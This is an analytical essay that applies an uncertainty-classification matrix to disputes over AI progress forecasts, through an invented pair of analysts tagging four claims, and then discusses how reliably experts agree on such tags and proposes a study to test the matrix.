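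Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, explains why the steps should be kept separate. METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research, but many people who expect slower progress doubt the next step because they think AI companies will struggle to collect the data they need in other fields. METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about that.

Splitting the dispute also changes the location of an uncertainty. The arrival date of TED-AI is an outcome for a team modelling AI development, but an input for a team modelling drug development, because it affects that system from outside. The two teams would be right to tag the date differently.

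Loose terms make it hard to tell which claim someone is discussing. Tadepalli uses "superintelligence" for TED-AI, while Mowshowitz (2026) also uses it for a SAR in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but expects TED-AI to follow quickly. He distinguishes several other events that a timeline might refer to, including the first large effects on the physical world, the point at which humans are effectively out of AI research, and the point after which they can no longer change the outcome. A SAR would not necessarily put humans out of AI research, because a company might prefer AI alone to humans alone and still get the best results from both together.

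The list of claims is not neutral either, because the first three follow the AI Futures Project's account of how events will unfold and only the fourth is about organisations. A hospital manager might have written one claim about AI and three about trials, regulators and doctors, which would give a reader who counted the rows a different idea of what the dispute was about. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which Narayanan and Kapoor started, makes the related point in its guide to the debate that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another.

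### The speed-up at Anthropic

For claim 1, Clara begins with METR's measurements. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR compared models using an index of their scores on many tests and estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Clara places the uncertainty under inputs, as system data, and classifies its level as statistical. Walker and colleagues use that level for uncertainty that analysts can describe "adequately in statistical terms", and a confidence interval seems to do that.

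Hugo points out that METR's estimate itself varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how its staff analysed the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it fell to 1.4 when the staff included other companies' models. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after an analyst has chosen a method. Hugo therefore calls this scenario uncertainty, which, according to the 2003 paper, can appear as "a range in the outcomes of an analysis due to different underlying assumptions".

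He also notices that claim 1 is about causes. METR ruled out one explanation, faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Tadepalli objects that it did not rule out growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which computing power for experiments at twice its usual trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

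Tadepalli also doubts the evidence on how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI had made their work up to 12 times faster. He had earlier calculated that a figure of 7 would be enough to explain a speed-up of about 1.6 times. But if AI really made a company's researchers 7 times faster, the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of them to losing the AI, and he suspects Anthropic's researchers would not accept this. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of an older one, their answers implied that AI made their work only about 1.3 times faster.

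Hugo sees this as a disagreement about model structure, because it concerns which causes produced the acceleration and how they combine. Even reducing METR's two figures to a single number depends on how the causes are assumed to combine. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. If the causes multiply and AI's share is 80 per cent on a logarithmic scale, the answer is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

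Clara and Hugo both classify the nature of the uncertainty as epistemic, because the acceleration has already happened and they lack knowledge about it. Anthropic has some of that knowledge, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Publishing the evidence might not settle the matter, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The uncertainty would still be epistemic, because it would come from limited knowledge rather than from variation in the acceleration itself.

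Their other tags would probably match if the claim were only that Anthropic's scores had risen about twice as fast under one stated method of analysis. Hugo could then accept "system data" and "statistical" without changing his mind about AI.

### A superhuman researcher by the end of 2027

Claim 2 is about the future, so the analysts need a model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a simple one for an easier milestone, the *automated coder*. This is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Let *u* be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals of *d* months, so the wait is

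*d* × log₂((*u* at the milestone − 1) / (*u* now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current *u* of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a *u* of 20 at the milestone. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the wait would be about 15 months, ending in November 2027.

Clara trusts the general shape of this curve and thinks the main question is how fast *u* − 1 doubles, so she puts the uncertainty under parameters. Hugo doubts the shape because he accepts Kapoor and colleagues' argument that AI is improving much faster on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones, so a trend in coding may not carry over to research. He puts the uncertainty under model structure, which the 2003 paper describes as uncertainty "about the form of the model itself".

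A modeller can move some of this uncertainty from one row to the other. If each doubling takes 15 per cent less time than the one before, for example, the wait falls from 21 months to about 17. Whether the doubling time shrinks at all is a question about structure, but it becomes a question about a parameter if the modeller adds the 15 per cent as an adjustable number.

The level is harder to decide. Clara argues that the uncertainty is statistical because the forecasters have given probabilities. Hugo replies that anyone can state a probability, and that the definition requires an adequate one.

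A range of 35 to 65 per cent doesn't settle this. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is a range of possible values for a speed, whereas 35 to 65 per cent is a range of probabilities for a single event. The probability range could mean that different forecasters chose different figures, in which case each would call the uncertainty statistical and the range would show how far they disagreed. It could also mean that a forecaster knows only roughly how likely the event is, which is closer to scenario uncertainty. Clara's tag would be easier to defend in either case under the later glossary by Kwakkel and colleagues, which accepts subjective probabilities.

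Hugo has good evidence that the probabilities lack an agreed basis. In August, the three authors gave very different dates for the automated coder, even though they had built their model together and knew the same data.

| Forecaster | 10 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
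| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The gap between the first and last dates is just over three years for Kokotajlo and more than 43 years for Lifland.

The model also did badly on its first test after August. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which made the fastest progress most likely, it had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Unlikely things happen, but this should reduce confidence in the model. Suppose Clara had been 90 per cent sure that the model was sound, and thought that a better model would have given this result a 40 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to

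(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.47

Lifland and colleagues kept the old model but used only the simulated futures that matched the new speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a SAR. They also extrapolated several trends without the full model and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Clara can answer that forecasters ought to change their probabilities when evidence arrives. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), then to November 2027 in August. She can also cite Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that most had underestimated progress. A model that was wrong because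 it was too cautious gives little support to people who expect even slower progress.

Those are good reasons to take the forecast seriously, but Hugo's tag fits the 2003 definitions better. Walker and colleagues reserve the statistical level for cases where analysts can describe the relationships in the model well, and these forecasters can't yet explain why their model failed. Clara could still defend her tag if she thinks the simple trends are reliable without the model, but that defence depends on her view of AI, which the tag was supposed to help explain.

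The nature dimension causes a different problem. Suppose a SAR needs a breakthrough, such as a way to train AI to judge which experiments are worth running. Hugo classifies the uncertainty as variability because the 2003 paper lists technological breakthroughs under that heading. Clara classifies it as epistemic because a training method either works or it doesn't, and researchers can find out which.

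The choice partly depends on how they model the breakthrough. Hugo might assume that such breakthroughs arrive at random, averaging either one a year or one every two years, and think the two rates equally likely. The chance of at least one in the next year is 63 per cent at the faster rate and 39 per cent at the slower rate, or 51 per cent overall. Even if he learned the true rate, he would remain very unsure whether a breakthrough would come that year. Clara, who thinks the answer depends on facts about training methods, wouldn't model breakthroughs as random arrivals.

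Research can reduce this uncertainty, but the most informative research would be an attempt to build the system, which would remove all doubt only once the breakthrough had happened. Forecasters can learn something earlier by measuring progress, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

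### From AI research to everything else

Claim 3 is that one ability will lead to another, so both analysts can put it under model structure. Hugo might object that the model wrongly leaves out the data AI companies would need from hospitals, factories and courts. His objection would be about the system's boundary, which the 2003 paper lists under both context and model structure, so he could still choose the same tag as Clara.

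They disagree most about level. The AI Futures Project's model treats TED-AI as another milestone of AI research, and its simulations give probabilities for how soon TED-AI would follow a SAR. Clara accepts that assumption and classifies the uncertainty as statistical. Hugo thinks nobody knows how skill at AI research would turn into skill at surgery or diplomacy. No one has observed a SAR, so there are no past cases to learn from. He chooses recognised ignorance, where "the scientific basis for developing scenarios is weak". A third analyst could list a fast transition, a slow one and none at all, decline to assign them probabilities, and choose scenario uncertainty.

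The two groups' own descriptions of their dispute do not determine how to classify it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, called their biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The AI Futures Project expected AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and eventually to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor described. An analyst who read this might add a context tag, because people with different paradigms may frame the whole problem differently.

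Claim 3 raises the same doubt about nature as claim 2. If the step to TED-AI needs its own breakthrough, Hugo can again classify the uncertainty as variability and Clara can classify it as epistemic.

### The pace of organisational change

Claim 4 depends much more on organisations. Suppose that developing a drug takes ten years, with three for discovery, six for clinical trials and one for official review. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls only to 7.3 years (0.3 + 6 + 1). To halve the original ten years, someone also has to cut the trials from 6 years to 3.7. A trial that measures how many patients survive for five years can't be that short, however well designed it is, unless regulators accept another kind of evidence.

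Uncertainty about how fast regulators and hospitals will change could go in at least three rows, partly because the 2003 definitions allow outside forces under both context and inputs. Clara works with a model of AI development that doesn't include hospitals, so she chooses context. Hugo models drug development and feeds in a forecast of when regulators will change their rules, so he chooses inputs. If he extended his model to show how regulators respond to new evidence, the same uncertainty would belong under model structure.

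The best location for the uncertainty depends on who will use the analysis. Walker and colleagues suggest dividing inputs into those the decision maker can control and those she can't. An AI company has to take the rules for clinical trials as given, but for the regulator they are a policy choice, and the uncertainty is about what would happen if she changed them. Kapoor and colleagues take a view similar to the regulator's when they ask how testing could be made faster. An analyst who entered six years of trials as a fixed parameter would leave their main question out of the model.

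The level again depends on what the analyst thinks AI is like. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, includes electricity and the internet among "normal" technologies, despite their enormous effects. Hugo is more doubtful than Clara about forecasts of AI, but if he thinks AI belongs with these technologies, he can use records of how quickly earlier inventions changed medicine to estimate probabilities, and choose statistical uncertainty. Clara expects TED-AI to design trials, run simulations and argue with regulators by itself, so she thinks the old records are a poor guide. She can list what might happen but not how likely it is, so she chooses scenario uncertainty.

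They should be able to agree on nature by selecting both categories. The uncertainty about whether a simulation can predict a drug's side effects is a gap in knowledge, and the uncertainty about how legislators, companies and patients would react is at least partly what the 2003 paper calls societal variability. Selecting both is correct, but it doesn't show which matters more.

### The completed classification

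In the table, "wording" means Clara and Hugo could choose different tags even if they agreed about AI, because the tag depends on the phrasing of the claim, the boundary of the model or the definition of the category. "View of AI" means their tags differ mainly because they expect different things from AI. "Stable" means both can readily defend the same tag.

| Claim | Dimension | Clara | Hugo | Result |
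|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Speed-up at Anthropic | Location | Inputs: system data | Model structure | Wording |
| | Level | Statistical | Scenario | Wording |
| | Nature | Epistemic | Epistemic | Stable |
| 2. SAR by the end of 2027 | Location | Parameters | Model structure | View of AI |
| | Level | Statistical | Scenario | View of AI |
| | Nature | Epistemic | Variability | Wording |
| 3. TED-AI within a year of a SAR | Location | Model structure | Model structure | Stable |
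| | Level | Statistical | Recognised ignorance | View of AI |
| | Nature | Epistemic | Variability | Wording |
| 4. Drug development in half the time | Location | Context | Inputs: driving forces | Wording |
| | Level | Scenario | Statistical | View of AI |
| | Nature | Both | Both | Stable |

Only three of the twelve pairs of tags are stable. Real analysts might agree more often, or disagree in ways not shown here.

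The location of claim 3 is stable partly because the claim has the form "if this happens, that will follow", which draws attention to the relationship between two events. If the claim were that TED-AI will arrive before 2028, Clara could put it under outcomes and Hugo could still choose model structure.

### Differences over values

Clara and Hugo could agree on all twelve tags and every probability and still disagree about whether to pause AI development. Suppose both think that a one-year pause would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point and delay useful new drugs by a year. Clara may consider this a good trade and Hugo may not, and the matrix has no row for that disagreement.

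Values that affect the question belong under context. Someone who fears a catastrophe may ask how soon a SAR could arrive, while someone who worries more about weak institutions may ask how hospitals and courts should adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay combines a description of AI, a prediction and advice on how to treat AI. An analyst would have to separate these before tagging them, since the prediction could be right even if the advice was bad.

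Some disagreements about policy are about what would happen rather than about values. Lifland and colleagues want a pause partly because they think companies could not control a SAR. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable AI to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on how well any one company trains its models. An analyst could turn both beliefs into further claims and tag them.

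Values can also affect a forecast. Claim 2 applies only if nobody deliberately slows development. If Clara drops that condition and asks when a SAR will arrive, she has to predict whether governments and companies will choose to pause. Their fear of a catastrophe and their desire for the benefits of AI then become driving forces in her model, and she has to put them under inputs.

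## Using the matrix as a diagnostic when analysts disagree

To use the matrix as a diagnostic, an analyst has to turn a tag into a recommendation. Krayer von Krauss gives the clearest rules for this. He suggests research where epistemic uncertainty dominates, because research may reduce it. Research is unlikely to help where variability dominates, so there he suggests that policymakers adapt the policy as they carry it out. For scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance, he wants experts to describe the uncertainty in words, because statistics would give an exaggerated impression of certainty.

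Walker and colleagues also match the type of plan to the level of uncertainty. For example, Captain Cook could chart his voyage round the world years in advance. Lewis and Clark, who explored the western United States, knew that they would meet forks in the road but not where or when. Situations like theirs call for adaptive plans or for robust ones, which work in many futures.

The table applies these rules to the town planning a reservoir.

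| Tag | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Research | Compare the exposed rain gauge with a sheltered one |
| Variability | Adaptive policy | Tighten water rations when the reservoir falls |
| Statistical | Report probabilities | Publish average rainfall with a margin of error |
| Scenario | Report in words; robust or adaptive plan | Describe several climates and leave room to raise the dam |
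| Recognised ignorance | Report in words; robust or adaptive plan | Explain which processes nobody understands, and monitor them |

The rules can lead to different choices. If the town's uncertainty about the future climate is mainly epistemic and at the scenario level, the nature tag favours research and the level tag favours a dam that engineers can raise later. If the town can afford only one, it has to decide which tag matters more. Kwakkel and colleagues consider level the most important dimension for this choice, which would favour the dam.

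Sometimes the way analysts classify an uncertainty makes no difference to the decision. Krayer von Krauss retells an example from Funtowicz and Ravetz about deforestation in the Himalayas. Estimates of how much fuelwood each person burned varied by a factor of almost 100, yet all serious studies agreed that the problem was real and urgent. Two analysts could have disagreed about whether this was statistical or scenario uncertainty without affecting what anyone should do. Analysts would do well to check whether a disagreement affects the decision before trying to resolve it.

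### The cost of unreliable tags

In Krayer von Krauss's two studies, pairs of experts agreed on the nature of an uncertainty only 53 and 51 per cent of the time. If two such experts followed his rules, one would recommend research and the other an adaptive policy for nearly half the uncertainties.

This also limits how often they can be right. Suppose that each uncertainty has exactly one correct tag, and that two analysts choose separately, each with the same chance *e* of being wrong. They disagree when one is right and the other is wrong, which has a probability of

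2*e*(1 − *e*)

For this to equal 47 per cent, *e* must be about 0.38, unless the analysts are wrong more often than right. Both would be right 38 per cent of the time and both wrong 14 per cent. If some uncertainties are harder to classify than others, the average error rate must be higher to produce the same disagreement. The calculation doesn't apply where two analysts use different models and are both right, but a client who must choose one response would be no better off.

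Tags this unreliable may be useless for deciding what to fund. Suppose a study costs €1 million and will save the town €3 million if the uncertainty is epistemic, but nothing if it is variability. The study is worth funding if the chance that the uncertainty is epistemic is above one in three. The town starts at 50 per cent and asks an analyst who is right 62 per cent of the time. If she chooses "variability", the chance falls to 38 per cent, which is still above one in three. The town should therefore fund the study whichever tag she chooses, so her answer doesn't affect the decision. If she were right 80 per cent of the time, a "variability" tag would lower the chance to 20 per cent, and the town should not fund the study.

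Agreement on all three tags at once is harder still. Nobody has measured it, so this calculation is hypothetical. Suppose two analysts agree on location 70 per cent of the time, on level 54 per cent and on nature 51 per cent. The figure for location is invented. The other two are roughly what the transgene silencing experts achieved, counting their scores for individual components as level tags. If agreement on one dimension is unrelated to agreement on the others, the analysts will match on all three for

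0.70 × 0.54 × 0.51 = 0.19

or about one uncertainty in five. If the dimensions are related, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 51 per cent. To match completely on 80 per cent of uncertainties, still assuming that the dimensions are unrelated, they would need to agree about 93 per cent of the time on each.

### Three uses and the agreement each needs

How much this matters depends on what people want from the matrix.

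| Use | What has to match | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist against oversights | Nothing, as long as somebody notices the gap | The team discusses an extra uncertainty |
| Common language for reports | What writers and readers mean by a tag | Readers misjudge how much the analysts know |
| Diagnosis that selects a remedy | The tag and the facts | The client pays for the wrong response |

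A checklist can work better when the people using it notice different things. If each of five analysts has an independent 30 per cent chance of noticing that the reservoir model leaves out groundwater, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If all five always noticed the same things, the chance would be only 30 per cent.

An agreement coefficient measures only part of what a common language needs, because it doesn't show whether readers understand the terms. Analysts could reach an alpha of 0.9 after a week's training while the councillors who read their report still thought "scenario uncertainty" meant that the experts were guessing. Krayer von Krauss recommends the completed grid for analysts who already know the framework. For everyone else, a writer can put the meaning beside the label, as in "scenario uncertainty (we can describe four climates but not say how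 likely each is)", though readers who have that explanation hardly need the label.

To choose a remedy, analysts also have to be right often enough, and how often depends on the costs. In the €1 million study example, the tag helps only if the analyst is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the study cost €1.5 million, the town would have no preference between its options before seeing the tag, so even a slightly reliable tag would help.

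### When different tags are informative

Krayer von Krauss considered the variety in his experts' answers a useful result. He also pointed out that a group can face more uncertainty than its members usually admit individually. If five hydrologists each give a town a confident but different probability of drought, the town should be less certain than any of them.

That is a good argument if the hydrologists disagree about droughts. But if two of them use "drought" to mean low rainfall and three use it to mean an empty reservoir, we can learn little about the risk of either from the spread in their answers. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues admitted in 2006 that they had trouble telling these two kinds of disagreement apart.

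Suppose two analysts tag 100 claims and really disagree about 30 of them. They give different tags to 24 of those 30. They also give different tags to 28 of the other 70, because they understand the categories differently. Of the 52 claims with different tags, only 24, or 46 per cent, involve a real disagreement. If better instructions cut the 28 misreadings to 7, the share rises to 24 out of 31, or 77 per cent. Fewer tags would differ, but each difference would be better evidence of a real disagreement. In either case, the tags would miss six real disagreements, because the analysts gave those claims the same tags.

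### Separating misreadings from real disagreements

The original authors suggested asking experts to justify their opinions. A fuller procedure could go like this:

1. Write the claim precisely, including the deadline, the decision it bears on and the research that people could afford.
2. Practise on shared cases that state all the relevant facts, and compare the answers with a key.
3. Tag the real claims separately, and keep these first tags.
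4. Write a sentence explaining each tag and another describing the evidence that would change it.
5. Compare the reasons, discuss them, and then tag the claims again separately.

The practice cases reveal misunderstandings before analysts classify the real claims. In one case, for example, engineers might know a pump's failure rate from thousands of identical pumps, and the new pump will run under the same conditions. An analyst who calls the chance of failure recognised ignorance has probably misread the scale. The cases should come from several fields, so that analysts learn the definitions instead of copying the tag from the nearest example.

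When written reasons don't show why two analysts differ, they can look for the cause by agreeing to assume some facts. In the earlier example of the herbicide-resistant weed, the agronomist chose "statistical uncertainty" and the ecologist chose "scenario uncertainty". A colleague could ask both to suppose that the field trials were large and representative. If the ecologist now chooses "statistical" too, they disagreed about the trials, and a larger trial might settle the matter. If she keeps her tag and explains that she never calls a forecast statistical, they disagree about what the word means. If she replies that the trials covered one season while she was thinking of the next twenty years, they have been tagging different claims and need to go back to the first step.

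Discussion can produce agreement for bad reasons. A junior analyst may adopt a professor's tag out of deference. Having analysts tag the claims again in private reduces this pressure, and asking them why they changed a tag helps expose it. If the reason is "I had misread the definition" or "I didn't know about the second trial", the change is probably an improvement.

All this takes time, so a team could limit the later steps to claims where the rival tags would lead to different recommendations.

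### Tie-break rules

Some differences will remain, and a report may still need a single tag. *Levels of Uncertainty*, a blog post about problem-solving, recommends always using the deepest level anyone proposes until an evidence-based argument persuades its proposers to accept another.

The origin of this rule is unclear. The post credits its four-level scale to its only listed source, a 2010 paper by Walker, Marchau and Swanson, but doesn't attribute the tie-break rule to anyone. The rule is not part of the 2003 matrix, which allows several levels for one uncertainty. Without better evidence, nobody should cite the rule as part of the matrix's method.

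The rule has some merit. Experts are often overconfident, and the rule protects a lone doubter from colleagues who would rather not hear about a problem. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims to know more. This is sensible for a checklist, since an unnecessary entry only adds a little discussion.

For other uses, adopting the deepest level that any analyst chose is too sensitive to one person's answer. Suppose each analyst has an independent 10 per cent chance of choosing recognised ignorance by mistake. The chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent with five analysts and 72 per cent with twelve. The official level would therefore tend to get deeper as the panel grew, even if nobody knew any less.

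The silencing experts' scores show how large the effect can be. Using averages, Krayer von Krauss tagged five of the nine components as statistical uncertainty, three as scenario uncertainty and one as ignorance. Using the deepest individual score for each component would tag none as statistical uncertainty, five as scenario uncertainty and four as ignorance. Six of the nine tags would change, four of them because of the same expert. That expert may have been right, but the rule would change those four tags even if the expert was wrong.

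Classifying an uncertainty as deeper than it is can be expensive. Walker, Marchau and Swanson (2010) report in *Addressing Deep Uncertainty Using Adaptive Policies* that adaptive policies often cost more at first than fixed ones, and that governments had rarely used them, partly because nobody had established how well they worked. Walker and colleagues also describe uncertainty as partly a matter of how satisfied people are with what they know, which depends on their values. If so, whoever is hardest to satisfy decides the level under the deepest-level rule.

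An analyst who chooses the deepest level of uncertainty because she thinks there may be outcomes that nobody has listed is also difficult to refute, since no list can prove her wrong. Under a fairer version of the rule, she would have to name a mechanism that she thinks people misunderstand, or a similar case in which the list turned out to be incomplete.

The rule doesn't help with location or nature, because neither ignorance nor variability is deeper than the other. A majority vote would produce a tag, but if the vote were as close as three to two, the tag would hide the disagreement. It is usually best to print the split and the reasons, such as "four statistical, one recognised ignorance, because of doubts about how the molecule works". When a client needs one recommendation, the analysts can compare the cost of acting on each tag if it turns out to be wrong. In the example of the €1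 million study, the town would weigh a wasted €1 million against a net saving of €2 million.

### A study of AI disputes

Researchers could test the matrix on disputes about AI, such as the one over how soon AI will take over AI research. The invented example of Clara and Hugo shows why such a test would matter. Clara's epistemic tag for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher would support paying for better measurements. Hugo's variability tag would support rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches a milestone.

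A reasonable design would use 60 claims, three from each of 20 disputes, and 24 analysts. Eight could be machine-learning researchers, eight forecasters or economists, and eight policy analysts. If analysts with the same background agree with each other more than with the others, that would suggest that shared training or beliefs affect their tags. At four minutes a claim, each analyst would need four hours.

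The result is more precise when analysts classify more claims. In the canola study, agreement between pairs of experts varied from item to item with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If AI claims vary as much, the 95 per cent margin of error for average agreement over *n* claims is about 1.96 × 0.12/√*n*. With two equally common tags, the margin for kappa is about twice that, or about ±0.18 for seven claims and ±0.06 for 60. The true margins would be wider, because claims from the same dispute resemble each other and the analysts are also a sample. The researchers should allow for this by resampling whole disputes and analysts when they calculate the intervals.

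Half the analysts in each group, chosen at random, would work from the 2003 definitions, and the other half from a codebook that settles the known overlaps between categories. For level, the codebook could turn the criteria of Kwakkel and colleagues into questions about whether the analyst can list the possibilities, rank them and give them probabilities. It should also state the time horizon because, as Kwakkel and colleagues point out, a one-year event can be a passing disturbance in a thirty-year analysis but a trend in a much shorter one.

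Both halves would also tag ten control claims that state all the relevant facts, so mistakes on these would reveal misreadings. The researchers would report separate coefficients, with intervals, for location, level and nature, and would count a small difference on level as less serious than a large one.

After a month, the analysts would tag 20 of the claims again without seeing their first answers. If they match their own earlier tags only 70 per cent of the time, then 65 per cent agreement between analysts is nearly as good as anyone could expect, and the problem is mostly that individual analysts are inconsistent. If they match their own tags 95 per cent of the time, the same 65 per cent would suggest lasting differences between analysts. Because AI can change a lot in a month, the researchers would have to supply a fixed set of evidence and ask about any news the analysts had seen.

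The most important part of the study would test whether the tags predict which evidence resolves a dispute. Each analyst would give a probability for every claim, then receive a short, randomly chosen packet of evidence. Some packets would contain better measurements, and others would contain evidence about the form of the model. If location tags are useful for diagnosis, measurements should shift the probabilities of analysts who chose "inputs" or "parameters" more than those of analysts who chose "model structure", and evidence about the model should do the reverse. Suppose Clara begins at 80 per cent and Hugo at 30. If packets that match their tags bring them to 65 and 45, the gap falls from 50 points to 20. If other packets of the same length and quality only reduce the gap to 45 points, the tags have helped to identify what the two disagreed about.

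The matrix should also have to predict better than a simpler method. Before seeing the matrix, the analysts could answer the question "What evidence would change your mind?" Other researchers would use those answers to predict which packets would change each analyst's view. If their predictions were as accurate as those based on the tags, people in a dispute could ask the question and skip the matrix.

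Krayer von Krauss suggested another test, in which people make a simulated decision after receiving information about uncertainty. The researchers could ask policymakers to choose between research, an adaptive policy and immediate action. Some would see only the analysts' probabilities, others would also see the tags, and others would see the written reasons instead of the tags. This would show whether the tags changed anyone's choice, and whether the written reasons would have the same effect.

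The agreement and prediction tests could produce different results. Analysts might agree closely on tags that predict nothing, perhaps because the codebook was easy to follow but defined the categories badly. Or they might agree poorly while each analyst's tags still predicted what would change that analyst's mind. In that case the matrix would work poorly as a shared vocabulary, but a mediator could still use it to decide what evidence to show each side.
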